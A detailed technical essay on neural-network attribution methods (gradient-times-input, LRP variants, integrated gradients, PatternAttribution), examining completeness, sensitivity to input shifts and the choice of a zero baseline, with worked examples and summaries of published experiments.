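The paper's abstract calls this equivalent to gradient-times-input, but the formula reduces to gradient-times-input only when $\tilde x = 0$. The formula also requires that all first-layer neurons share one root point. If each has its own fixed root point, paths to the same feature start from different reference values, and the formula no longer holds with any one of them.

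Most of the rules in the table don't satisfy these conditions. Only LRP-0 keeps every reference fixed, at zero. Under the basic rule without bias terms, the root point of $h_1$ changes from $(2/3, 1/3)$ to $(1/2, 1/2)$ when the input changes from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The proposition therefore doesn't show that LRP-gamma or alpha-1-beta-0 is equivalent to gradient-times-input.

Sixt and Landgraf raise a different objection for root points that move with the input. In the full recursion, the relevance passed to the layer below also depends on how the root points change with the activations. The theory puts almost no restriction on that change, so they conclude that the theory can justify any explanation. They derive the term for this dependence but don't construct root points that would produce an arbitrary heatmap.

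A single neuron is enough to show how much freedom there is. Suppose we want $h_1$ to pass $a$ of its relevance of 4 to $x_1$ and $4 - a$ to $x_2$. The point

$$\left(2 - \frac{a}{2},\; \frac{a}{2} - 1\right)$$

always lies on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, so it is a root point of $h_1$ and produces that split. For example, $(2, -1)$ gives everything to $x_2$. Requiring non-negative references limits $a$ to values between 2 and 4 but still doesn't determine it.

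The LRP rules used in practice are less arbitrary than this, because each fixes a direction in advance and treats $c_j$ as constant, which removes the extra term. The theory shows which reference each direction implies, but it gives no reason to prefer one direction over another. PatternAttribution, a later method by Kindermans and colleagues, learns the directions from data.

### Rules that ignore later layers

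Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that alpha-1-beta-0 heatmaps barely depend on a network's later layers, including the layer that decides between the classes. For one photograph in the image classifier VGG-16, the heatmap for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one for "King Charles spaniel".

The cause is that the rule passes down only non-negative shares. In the running example at $(2, 1)$, it divides the relevance of $h_1$ between the features in the ratio 2 to 1 and gives all the relevance of $h_2$ to $x_1$. So $x_2$ receives between zero and a third of the total, whatever happens above the hidden layer. If we change the output to $2h_1 + 10h_2$, raising $x_2$ lowers the output, and LRP-0 gives $x_2$ a score of −8. Alpha-1-beta-0 still gives it 4/3.

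Each further layer narrows the range of possible results. One backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, provided the matrices converge to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes the difference in scale, so the heatmap retains almost no information from the later layers.

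The theorem describes infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They found it for alpha-1-beta-0 and for the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Much larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ avoided it but produced noisy maps. DeepLIFT also avoided it, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. Sixt and colleagues exempt the basic LRP rule because it equals gradient-times-input in ReLU networks. The basic rule, with its distant zero reference, thus responds to the whole network, while alpha-1-beta-0, with its nearer references, can produce maps that no longer depend on the class they are supposed to explain.

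### Replies and the choice of rule

Two of LRP's developers, Leila Arras and Wojciech Samek, replied in a 2022 paper with Ahmed Osman. They had found that alpha-1-beta-0 highlighted the correct objects in the question-answering task, and suggested that the problem might become dominant only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf tested this by training the same type of network to 93.5% accuracy and comparing heatmaps for 1,000 examples. The heatmap highlighted different objects when the question changed, but it did not visibly change when they explained a wrong answer instead of the right one. They attribute the success on the original task to the network's design, which combines the question with every pair of image locations before the final layers. The heatmap can therefore locate the objects in the question without reflecting the evidence for a particular answer.

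Another response is to mix rules. Sixt and Landgraf report that using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and alpha-1-beta-0 in the convolutional layers made heatmaps differ between classes again. But the convolutional part remained insensitive to its own later layers. If the last convolutional layer has an 8-by-8 grid of locations, the layers above it can do little more than brighten or darken the corresponding patches of a fixed map.

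LRP's developers treat this choice of rules as part of using the method. Samek and colleagues suggest trying several combinations of rules when a task has an objective measure of explanation quality. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, their default is alpha-1-beta-0 in every hidden layer, the kind of setting that Sixt and colleagues criticise. Montavon, Binder and colleagues advise users to inspect the layers' properties and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Sixt and Landgraf object that this leaves both the rules and the root points to the user's preference. In effect, the user has to choose how the references are set instead of choosing a baseline input.

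*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the alpha-beta rules without root points. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players, one for positive contributions and one for negative, move from the output towards the inputs. The players choose each route with a probability that depends on its contribution, and a feature's relevance comes from the signed weight of the routes that reach it. This derivation covers the whole alpha-beta family, whereas deep Taylor decomposition justifies only alpha-1-beta-0. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are still free settings that determine how much the two kinds of route count. In its experiments on image classifiers, the paper selects settings by how well the heatmaps locate objects.

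## How well the scores add up to the difference from a zero input

No theorem determines how close the gradient-times-input scores come to adding up to $f(x) - f(0)$ in a trained network with bias terms, so researchers have had to measure it. Some tests check each feature's score, others only the total, and others the sum over a chosen set of features, so a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

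### Networks trained with and without bias terms

Hesse and colleagues tested their homogeneity proof in 2021 on three image classifiers. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and a variant of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, once with bias terms and once without. They then compared each feature's gradient-times-input score $A_i$ with its score $\text{IG}_i$ from integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and averaged the relative difference

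$$\frac{|\text{IG}_i - A_i|}{|\text{IG}_i|}$$

over all features and all validation images. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Difference with bias terms | Difference without | Top-5 accuracy with bias terms | Top-5 accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
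| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

A map that scored every pixel zero would differ from integrated gradients by 100% on this measure. For VGG16 with bias terms, gradient-times-input was therefore hardly closer to integrated gradients than an all-zero map.

However, this measure can be large for features with small scores even when the absolute difference is small. In the running example at $(2, 1)$, gradient-times-input gives $(6, 1)$ and integrated gradients gives $(14/3, 1/3)$. The relative difference is 29% for the first feature and 200% for the second, so the average is 114%, although the sum of the scores is only 40% too high. An image has many pixels that barely matter, and these could account for much of the difference in the table. The figures measure how much the two methods disagree feature by feature, not how far the totals are from $f(x) - f(0)$.

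Without bias terms, the disagreement almost disappears, as the proof implies it should. Hesse and colleagues attribute what remains to approximating the integral numerically, with 128 steps. But the gradient of a network without bias terms is the same at every point on the line from the origin to the input, except at the origin itself, so the number of steps should hardly matter. Rounding errors or the way the software handles the origin seem more likely causes.

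Removing the bias terms lowered the accuracy of image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2016 by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. It made almost no difference to a small network that predicts from medical survey data whether a person will be alive ten years later. The image classifier results are older, and Hesse and colleagues advise checking each new model before removing its bias terms.

They also tested the scores by blurring pixels in order of importance. On the AlexNet without bias terms, gradient-times-input did as well as integrated gradients. They left gradient-times-input out of the test on the ordinary AlexNet, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 79% difference makes its maps worse.

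Deleting the bias terms from a trained network is riskier than training without them. Grabska-Barwińska set the bias terms to zero in more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers. Five of the six networks without batch normalization lost less than 1% accuracy, but most of the others stopped working. She then gradually shrank the bias terms of ResNet-50 while retraining it, and it kept more than 99% of its performance. In the retrained network, the activation-times-gradient scores for her gazelle photograph added up to the class score of 20.2 in every layer.

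Her results for VGG-16 seem hard to reconcile with the 97.8% in the table. When she removed the network's bias terms, its activation-times-gradient maps barely changed, with correlations above 0.95 in every layer, which suggests that the bias terms had little influence on the scores. The results may differ because a correlation depends mostly on the large scores, while an average relative difference can depend mostly on the small ones. The two studies also used separately trained copies of the network, whose bias terms may have differed in importance.

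### Attribution error

Cui and Fan propose judging methods by the total alone. Their attribution error is the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output that the scores are supposed to explain:

$$\Big|\sum_i A_i - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)\Big|.$$

They prefer this to comparing heatmaps with the parts of an image that people consider important, because a network may rely on other parts. They also reject tests that remove features and record the change in the output, because removing a feature disrupts its relationships with the others.

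The correct total depends on the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues note that image models give a near-zero prediction for a black image, so the scores divide up nearly the whole output. Cui and Fan think the near-zero prediction is mainly an effect of the softmax. The box coordinates from the object detector DETR don't go through a softmax and are not near zero for a black image.

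Cui and Fan measured the error on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a VGG classifier. They used feature maps from five stages of the network as the input to be explained. A one-step method close to gradient-times-input had an error of 9.28 at the earliest stage and 0.87 at the last. Integrated gradients with 256 steps had errors of 0.18 and 0.13 at the same stages. Cui and Fan attribute the one-step method's improvement to less nonlinear processing between the later feature maps and the output.

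Cui and Fan found a similar gap for DETR's class scores on 1,194 photographs. ODAM, which also uses a single gradient, had an error of 15.85, compared with 2.66 for integrated gradients on the same feature maps. An error of 2.66 means the numerical integral was still inexact, even though they used 2,000 steps for the most difficult images.

These experiments score feature maps inside the network, so they don't measure the error of gradient-times-input or LRP at the pixels. The one-step methods also have a different implicit baseline, a feature map of zeros instead of a black image. Cui and Fan acknowledge that a direct comparison with ODAM is therefore not strictly appropriate.

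A more basic problem with attribution error is that a small error shows only that the sum is right. Dividing $f(x) - f(0)$ equally among all the features gives an error of zero in any network, even though this division doesn't depend on the weights. In the running example, the basic LRP rule without bias terms, alpha-1-beta-0 and the squared-weights rule give different scores but all have an attribution error of zero, so we can't use the error to choose among them.

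With integrated gradients, the exact integral always adds up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Attribution error therefore measures only how well the software has approximated the integral, which makes it a good check on whether there are enough steps. With gradient-times-input, a large error means that the scores are not an exact comparison with the baseline.

Grabska-Barwińska's retrained ResNet-50 provides a test of whether a correct total makes a better explanation. She removed pixels, starting with the least important, and measured how much of the image she could remove before the predicted class changed. She compared this with the result of using a map made for a different image. The retrained network's signed maps were better in many hidden layers, but its best maps, from the top two layers, were no better than before retraining. Its gradient-times-input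 maps at the pixels didn't improve either. She concluded that completeness has little impact on interpretability. This result covers only one network and one kind of test, but it is a reason not to use the total to measure overall quality.

### Sensitivity-n

A stricter test is to check the sums for smaller sets of features as well as for all of them. Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n. A method has it for a given $n$ if

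$$\sum_{i \in S} A_i = f(x) - f(x_{S=0}) \quad \text{for every set } S \text{ of } n \text{ features},$$

where $x_{S=0}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. When $n = 1$, each score must equal the fall in output when that feature alone is set to zero. Occlusion, a method that uses exactly this fall as the score, therefore passes for $n = 1$ by definition.

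In the running example at $(2, 1)$, these are the falls that each method's scores predict:

| | $x_1$ set to 0 | $x_2$ set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fall | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT from zero | 14/3 | 1/3 | 5 |
| Gradient-times-input and LRP-0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

No pair of scores could match all three columns, because the two features interact and one number per feature can't represent an interaction. The first two columns require scores of 5 and 1, which add up to 6, but the actual fall for both features is 5.

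Ancona and colleagues generalise this in their Proposition 4, which states that the methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. The proof assumes, not quite correctly, that every nonlinear model has two features whose separate effects don't add up to their joint effect. The function $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$ is nonlinear, but its features don't interact, and all the methods in the table pass for every $n$. The methods fail for some $n$ when features interact, as they will in practically any useful deep network.

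Because exact agreement was unattainable, Ancona and colleagues measured the correlation between the summed scores for random sets of features and the actual changes in output. The sets ranged from a single feature to about 80% of all features. The researchers tested their networks for handwritten digits, two other image classifiers, and two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

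Occlusion did best for very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effects of many features. For one digit, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those that integrated gradients ranked highest had more effect.

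In a digit network with tanh activations, gradient-times-input matched occlusion more closely than the other gradient-based methods did. This suggests that the slope at the input was close to the average slope as each pixel alone rose from zero. In the large image classifier Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. In the shallow film-review network, all the methods gave equivalent results, with nearly perfect correlations for almost every set size, so the network must have been close to linear on these reviews.

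Correlation ignores scale, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the sums are right. For the earlier function $\max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 2)$, the gradient-times-input scores correlate perfectly with the actual falls but are twice as large. The test also can't check completeness, because a correlation needs several sets and only one set contains all the features. It supports claims about which sets of features matter more, but not the claim that the scores measure a difference from a zero input.

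Tests of this kind are still common. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes a popular measure of fidelity that sets removed features to baseline values and correlates their summed scores with the change in output. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) deletes one image patch at a time and compares each patch's score with the drop in the class score. Its protocol matches the training images to the test images, so the deletions don't produce unfamiliar inputs. This answers part of Cui and Fan's objection to removal tests, but deleting single patches still favours methods designed to predict single deletions. *NObSP* (2026) warns more generally that no evaluation metric is neutral across families of attribution methods.

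### A comparison with known physics

In August 2026, Higgs and colleagues compared attribution scores with the physics that a network had learned to approximate. Their network forecasts the Lorenz-63 system 0.25 time units ahead, with a typical error of less than 1% on test data. Because the system's equations are known exactly, the researchers could calculate, without using the network, the true derivative $J_{ji}$ of each forecast variable $j$ with respect to each starting variable $i$. Meteorologists call this set of derivatives the tangent-linear model.

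They used the true derivatives to build three references, each with the formula of an existing method. Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean state of the system:

| Reference | Formula | Corresponding methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-linear model | $J_{ji}(x)$ | Plain gradient |
| State-weighted | $x_i\, J_{ji}(x)$ | Gradient-times-input and LRP |
| Path-integrated | $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 J_{ji}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)\, d\alpha$ | Integrated gradients and Shapley values |

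SHAP is based on Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. Higgs and colleagues calculated the correlations between all the methods and references and found three clusters, which correspond to the rows of the table.

Gradient-times-input had a correlation of 0.95 with both LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma, but only 0.68 with alpha-1-beta-0. The correlation with LRP-epsilon is probably below 1 because the stabilising constant was fairly large, at 0.1. LRP-gamma and alpha-1-beta-0 were each applied only in the penultimate layer, with LRP-epsilon used everywhere else. The result for LRP-gamma therefore doesn't show that this rule generally behaves like gradient-times-input. For alpha-1-beta-0, changing the rule in that one layer was enough to lower the correlation from 0.95 to 0.68.

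They also compared the sizes of the scores, ignoring their signs. Excluding alpha-1-beta-0, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 when a method and a reference shared a formula, and 0.19 to 0.33 when they didn't. The signs were less informative because they agreed in 65% to 76% of cases even when the formulas differed.

Gradient-times-input and its reference use the same formula, so their close match is not evidence for the zero reading. If the network has learned the right derivatives, multiplying them by $x_i$ gives the right products, whatever those products mean. The match would hold even if both formulas used $x_i - 7$ instead of $x_i$. Higgs and colleagues treat each reference as a ground truth only for its own family of methods.

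The match tests whether the network has learned the derivatives, which accurate forecasts don't guarantee. For six of the seven methods, agreement with the corresponding reference was worst in the stable parts of the system, even though the network's forecasts were best there. Errors grow slowly in those parts, so a network can forecast well with the wrong derivatives.

The path-integrated reference is more relevant to the zero reading because it compares two states. Its scores add up to the difference between the forecast from $x$ and the forecast from the mean state, for the same reason that integrated gradients satisfies completeness. The network's inputs are standardised, so the mean state is zero. In this study, integrated gradients therefore makes the comparison that gradient-times-input is supposed to make under the zero reading. Yet the two methods ended up in different clusters,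 which suggests that gradient-times-input approximates a comparison with zero poorly in this network.

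## How shifting the input data changes the explanation

In the Lorenz experiment, zero stood for the mean state only because Higgs and colleagues had standardised the data. They point out that zero in the system's original coordinates is an unstable equilibrium that the system never visits, so gradient-times-input would explain departures from that equilibrium instead. The meaning of a zero input therefore depends on preprocessing. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used this dependence as an objection to gradient-times-input, LRP and some uses of integrated gradients.

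### Adding a constant to every input

Suppose we add the same vector $m$ to every input and subtract $w_j \cdot m$ from the bias term of each first-layer neuron $j$, where $w_j$ lists the neuron's weights. The two changes cancel inside the neuron:

$$w_j \cdot (x + m) + (b_j - w_j \cdot m) = w_j \cdot x + b_j.$$

Every activation therefore stays the same, and so does the output. The gradient doesn't change either, because the weights are the same and the same neurons are active. But feature $i$ now has the value $x_i + m_i$, so its gradient-times-input score becomes

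$$A_i = (x_i + m_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 changes in the same way. Kindermans and colleagues say this violates what they call input invariance, the requirement that an explanation match the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. Because the shift doesn't change the predictions, they hold that it shouldn't change the explanation either.

In the running example at $(2, 1)$, a shift of $m = (-2, -1)$ changes the input to $(0, 0)$ and the bias terms from −1 and 0 to 2 and 1. The hidden neurons still take the values 2 and 1, the output is still 5, and the gradient is still $(3, 1)$. But both features now score 0, and the bias terms account for the whole output.

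The new score multiplies the gradient by $x_i - (-m_i)$, which is the feature's distance from $-m_i$ in the original encoding. Choosing an encoding thus has the same effect as choosing a baseline:

| Shift $m$ | Encoded input | Original input now encoded as zero | Scores | Share of the bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (6, 1) | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 2 |
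| (−2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 4 |
| (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 5 |

With the shift $(-2, 0)$, the second feature ranks above the first. With $(-2, -1)$, the input equals the reference, so there is no difference to attribute to the features.

The other LRP rules don't all react like this. The shift affects only the inputs and the first-layer bias terms, so the relevance that reaches the first hidden layer stays the same, and whether the explanation changes depends only on the rule for the last backward step. The squared-weights rule still gives $(5/2, 5/2)$, since its shares depend only on the weights. The basic rule without bias terms is undefined at $(0, 0)$, where its denominators are zero. The bias contributions in the full-gradient representation also change, from $(-2, 0)$ to $(4, 1)$.

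### The experiments on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value and built a second network for the shifted digits by adjusting the bias terms to cancel the shift. This construction guarantees that the two networks are equally accurate, and both were 98.3% accurate.

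The plain gradient gave identical heatmaps for the two networks. So did Guided Backprop, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, and PatternNet, which replaces the weights in that pass with directions learned from data. The attribution methods gave mixed results, both for this uniform shift and for a second shift in the form of a checkerboard:

| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered shift |
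|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | Changed | Changed |
| LRP with a zero reference | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same |

Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so the uniform shift changes which pixels can get a nonzero score. In the first encoding, the black background is 0, so only the strokes of the digit can get one. In the second, the background is −1 and fully white strokes are 0, so the background can get a nonzero score but those strokes can't.

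With a black baseline, the explanation stays the same under the uniform shift because Kindermans and colleagues set all the baseline's pixels to the lowest value in the dataset. That value falls from 0 to −1 along with the data, so the difference between image and baseline doesn't change. Under the checkered shift, an image that used to be black becomes a checkerboard, but the baseline is still a single shade, so the checkerboard appears in the heatmap.

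The same failure occurs in the running example. Suppose the lowest value of each feature in the data is 0. After the shift $(-2, -1)$, the lowest value across all features is −2, so the baseline becomes $(-2, -2)$ when it should be $(-2, -1)$. Integrated gradients then gives $(4, 0)$ instead of $(14/3, 1/3)$. Using each feature's own minimum as its baseline would avoid this, and would also work for the checkered digits.

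Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone could choose the shift to produce a particular explanation. To give an input $x$ the scores $\hat s$, we solve the shifted formula for $m$:

$$m_i = \frac{\hat s_i}{\partial f(x)/\partial x_i} - x_i.$$

For example, a shift of $(-5/3, 5)$ changes the scores in the running example from $(6, 1)$ to $(1, 6)$. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as $\hat s$ and kept the shift between −0.3 and 0.3 at every pixel so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the heatmaps of every attribution method they tested except PatternAttribution.

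The attack targets one image, because its formula uses that image's gradient. The attacker must also control the preprocessing and the bias terms. Kindermans and colleagues accept that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit. They worry more about audio and language models, where a manipulated or accidental offset would be harder to see.

### How PatternAttribution avoids the problem

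Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) introduced PatternAttribution in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They divide an input into a signal, which varies with the quantity the model predicts, and a distractor, which the model must cancel. In their example, the inputs are $x_1 = y + \epsilon$ and $x_2 = \epsilon$, where $y$ is the quantity to predict and $\epsilon$ is noise. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly.

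For $y = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, gradient-times-input gives $(0.8, -0.3)$. The noise cancels in the output but remains in both scores, which Kindermans and colleagues blame for the noisy look of LRP-0 maps. PatternAttribution first estimates the direction in which the data vary with the output:

$$a = \frac{\text{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2},$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of $y$. Here $a = (1, 0)$. Each feature then receives $w_i a_i$ times the output, so the scores are $(0.5, 0)$. In a deep network, the method applies the same step to every neuron on the way back.

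Covariance depends only on deviations from the mean, so adding a constant to the data doesn't affect it. If we add 1 to every $x_2$ and compensate with a bias term of 1, gradient-times-input gives $(0.8, -1.3)$, while PatternAttribution still gives $(0.5, 0)$. In deep Taylor decomposition terms, the neuron's root point has moved with the data.

This argument works for linear neurons, but the formula that both papers print for ReLU neurons doesn't have the same protection. Before rescaling, it sets the pattern to

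$$E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y],$$

where $E_+$ averages over the inputs that activate the neuron and $E$ averages over all inputs. Shifting the data by $m$ adds $m\,(E_+[y] - E[y])$ to this, which isn't zero for a neuron that is sometimes off. Suppose the two-input model ends in a ReLU, $y$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise is independent with mean zero. Adding 1/3 to $x_2$ then changes the rescaled pattern from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$. Replacing $E[y]$ with $E_+[y]$ would restore invariance.

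The published heatmaps nevertheless look the same before and after the shift. The software may have used a different formula, or the change may have been too small to see. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the original experiment compared the heatmaps only by eye, and uses rank correlation to measure invariance instead.

PatternAttribution did well in a separate test on the image classifier VGG-16, where removing the patches it ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence faster than removing those ranked highest by the other signal estimators. But unlike gradient-times-input, its scores describe where the signal is in the data, so they can change with the dataset even when the model doesn't. In the two-input example, raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1, yet PatternAttribution gives $x_2$ a score of zero because $x_2$ carries no information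 about $y$ by itself.

### Whether a changed explanation is a wrong one

Kindermans and colleagues describe the changed attributions as incorrect, but that doesn't follow under the zero reading. Zero is a black image in the first MNIST encoding and a white image in the second, so the two heatmaps estimate comparisons with different images and need not match. A similar objection applies under the local reading, because its split into feature terms and a constant also depends on where zero lies.

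These replies justify the arithmetic, but they don't help a user who doesn't know which comparison the software made. People usually choose an encoding because it makes training easier, or inherit it with a pretrained network. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for attribution studies, with the reference as one of its items. For gradient-times-input, stating the reference requires stating the preprocessing too.

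Shifting the baseline along with the data removes the discrepancy. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) makes this a formal requirement called affine scale invariance. If we convert both the input and the baseline from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjust the model to accept Celsius, the scores should stay the same. Integrated gradients meets this requirement. In the shifted running example, the old zero baseline becomes $(-2, -1)$, and the scores are again $(14/3, 1/3)$.

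Gradient-times-input has no baseline that can be converted along with the data, so its score depends on where the input scale puts zero. If a model's output is twice the temperature in Celsius, the score at 10 °C is 20. In Fahrenheit the input is 50 and the derivative is about 1.11, so the score is about 56. In kelvins the score is about 566. Converting metres to feet would not change the score, because both scales start at the same zero and the conversion factor cancels. The plain gradient is unaffected by a shift but changes with the size of the unit. It is 2 in both Celsius and kelvins but about 1.11 in Fahrenheit, so passing the shift test doesn't make it independent of the encoding in general.

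One fix is one-step integrated gradients, which multiplies the gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, where $x'$ is the baseline. If the baseline moves with the data, the scores for the running example are $(6, 1)$ in every encoding, but the user has to choose the baseline.

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) concludes that a non-uniform shift creates an entirely new model, whose explanations can't match the original ones even if the zero baseline receives the same shift. This is wrong for the construction of Kindermans and colleagues. Each point on the new path is an old point plus $m$, and the new model's gradient there equals the original model's gradient at the old point. The difference between input and baseline is also unchanged. The mismatch may arise because convolutional layers normally use one bias term for all positions in an image, and a single number can't cancel a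 shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

### Invariance as a test of explanations

*Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which deals with autonomous driving, still includes input invariance among the requirements for trustworthy explanations. But passing the test is weak evidence of quality. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that a method whose scores never depend on the input or the model is invariant to everything but gives the user no information about a particular prediction.

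Some of the methods that passed the shift test depend very little on the network's later layers. Sixt and colleagues replaced the last layer of an image classifier with random weights, which should change any explanation of its output. The Guided Backprop map stayed identical. The PatternAttribution map switched its sign, and further measurements showed that it retained little information from the later layers. Gradient-times-input avoids this loss of information, although it fails the shift test.

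In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) uses another kind of invariance test, which changes a model's parameters without changing the function it computes. Multiplying one set of weights by a constant and dividing a paired set by the same constant can leave every output unchanged but reorder a ranking based on parameter gradients. Input gradients depend only on the function, so they stay the same and gradient-times-input passes this test. The two networks in the shift test compute different functions. Their outputs match when one receives $x$ and the other receives $x + m$, but generally differ when both receive the same input.

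Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data before computing attributions. If the user always subtracts each feature's mean, gradient-times-input gives the same answer whatever constant shift was applied. But subtracting each feature's minimum would work just as well. If the means in the running example are $(1, 1)$ and the minimums are $(0, 0)$, subtracting the means gives $(3, 0)$ and subtracting the minimums gives $(6, 1)$. Both results are invariant, but only the second shows any contribution from the second feature. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation is not a systematic way to select a reference, and Higgs and colleagues add that the mean may itself be a state that can't occur.

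## Whether zero stands for a missing feature

A user who always normalises the data in the same way knows which input the software encodes as zero. Comparing with this input may still be uninformative, because scores read as comparisons with zero are only as good as zero is at representing a missing feature.

### The case for zero

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score for a baseline is near zero and that the baseline contains no signal. If the score is near zero, a reader can treat the attributions as shares of the prediction and ignore the baseline.

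The second check is needed because the first is too easy to pass. An attacker can change a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly so that a classifier's score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions relative to the altered photograph could contain artefacts from the microscope. The running example has the same problem. Its output is 0 at $(0, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, and integrated gradients from these baselines gives $(2, 1)$ the scores $(14/3, 1/3)$, $(4.5, 0.5)$ and $(5, 0)$ respectively.

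Sundararajan and colleagues think a black image and an image of random noise each pass both checks for object recognition, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. This argument for black is about appearance, and it has the same weakness as the argument from sharp heatmaps.

Ancona and colleagues call zero "reasonable, although arbitrary". They point out that any baseline has to consist of ordinary input values, so the network can't distinguish a missing feature from one that happens to have the baseline value. Averaging the prediction over plausible replacements for a feature would avoid this, but they found the existing technique extremely slow, limited to images and only marginally better than a fixed baseline.

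### What zero means in different kinds of data

| Data and encoding | What zero represents | Does it occur in real inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, pixels from 0 to 1 | Black | Yes |
| Photographs, pixels from −1 to 1 | Mid-grey | Yes |
| Standardised measurements | The average value | Yes for one feature, perhaps not for all at once |
| DNA, one-hot encoding | No letter at a position | No |
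| Text, word embeddings | A vector that no word has | No |
| Lorenz-63, raw coordinates | An unstable equilibrium | No |

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, gradient-times-input gives every black pixel a score of zero. If a classifier recognises crows by their black feathers, the heatmap can highlight the sky around the bird but not the feathers. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives black pixels a score of zero, a problem that *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) calls "baseline blindness".

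Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images. That seems too strong for handwritten digits on a black background, where an image with no digit is entirely black. But even there, a black pixel can be evidence. The gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8, and they get no credit when the baseline is black.

Ancona and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling their images from −1 to 1, so the background of each digit was −1 and the strokes were 1. Zero was therefore mid-grey, and their tests "removed" a pixel by turning it grey. Both strokes and background could receive nonzero scores, but it is less obvious that a grey patch represents missing information.

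Zero may also represent a missing signal better than a missing reading within one. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explains networks that detect depression from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. It treats an all-zero recording as the absence of a signal, which is sensible for a dead channel. But a working channel's voltage swings around its average, so if that average is zero, many readings are close to zero without being missing. The paper also tries a baseline of random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data, which removes the patterns over time but keeps the typical size of the signal.

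Gradient-times-input can give a variable a low score because it is close to the reference, even where the forecast depends heavily on it. For standardised data, Higgs and colleagues consider it right that a variable near its mean gets a low score, because they hold that near-average conditions have little influence on the forecast. But in their maps of the Lorenz system, the plain gradient is largest near the centre, where $x$ and $y$ are both close to zero, and gradient-times-input gives both variables low scores there. The system's states form two lobes, and a small change in $x$ or $y$ near the centre can send the system to the other lobe.

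In raw Lorenz coordinates, the origin passes the near-zero check perfectly. The system's equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z,$$

and all three rates are zero when $x = y = z = 0$. The correct forecast from the origin is therefore the origin itself. But the system never visits this state, so a network that learned from its trajectory has no examples there and might forecast something else. A neutral output doesn't make a baseline realistic.

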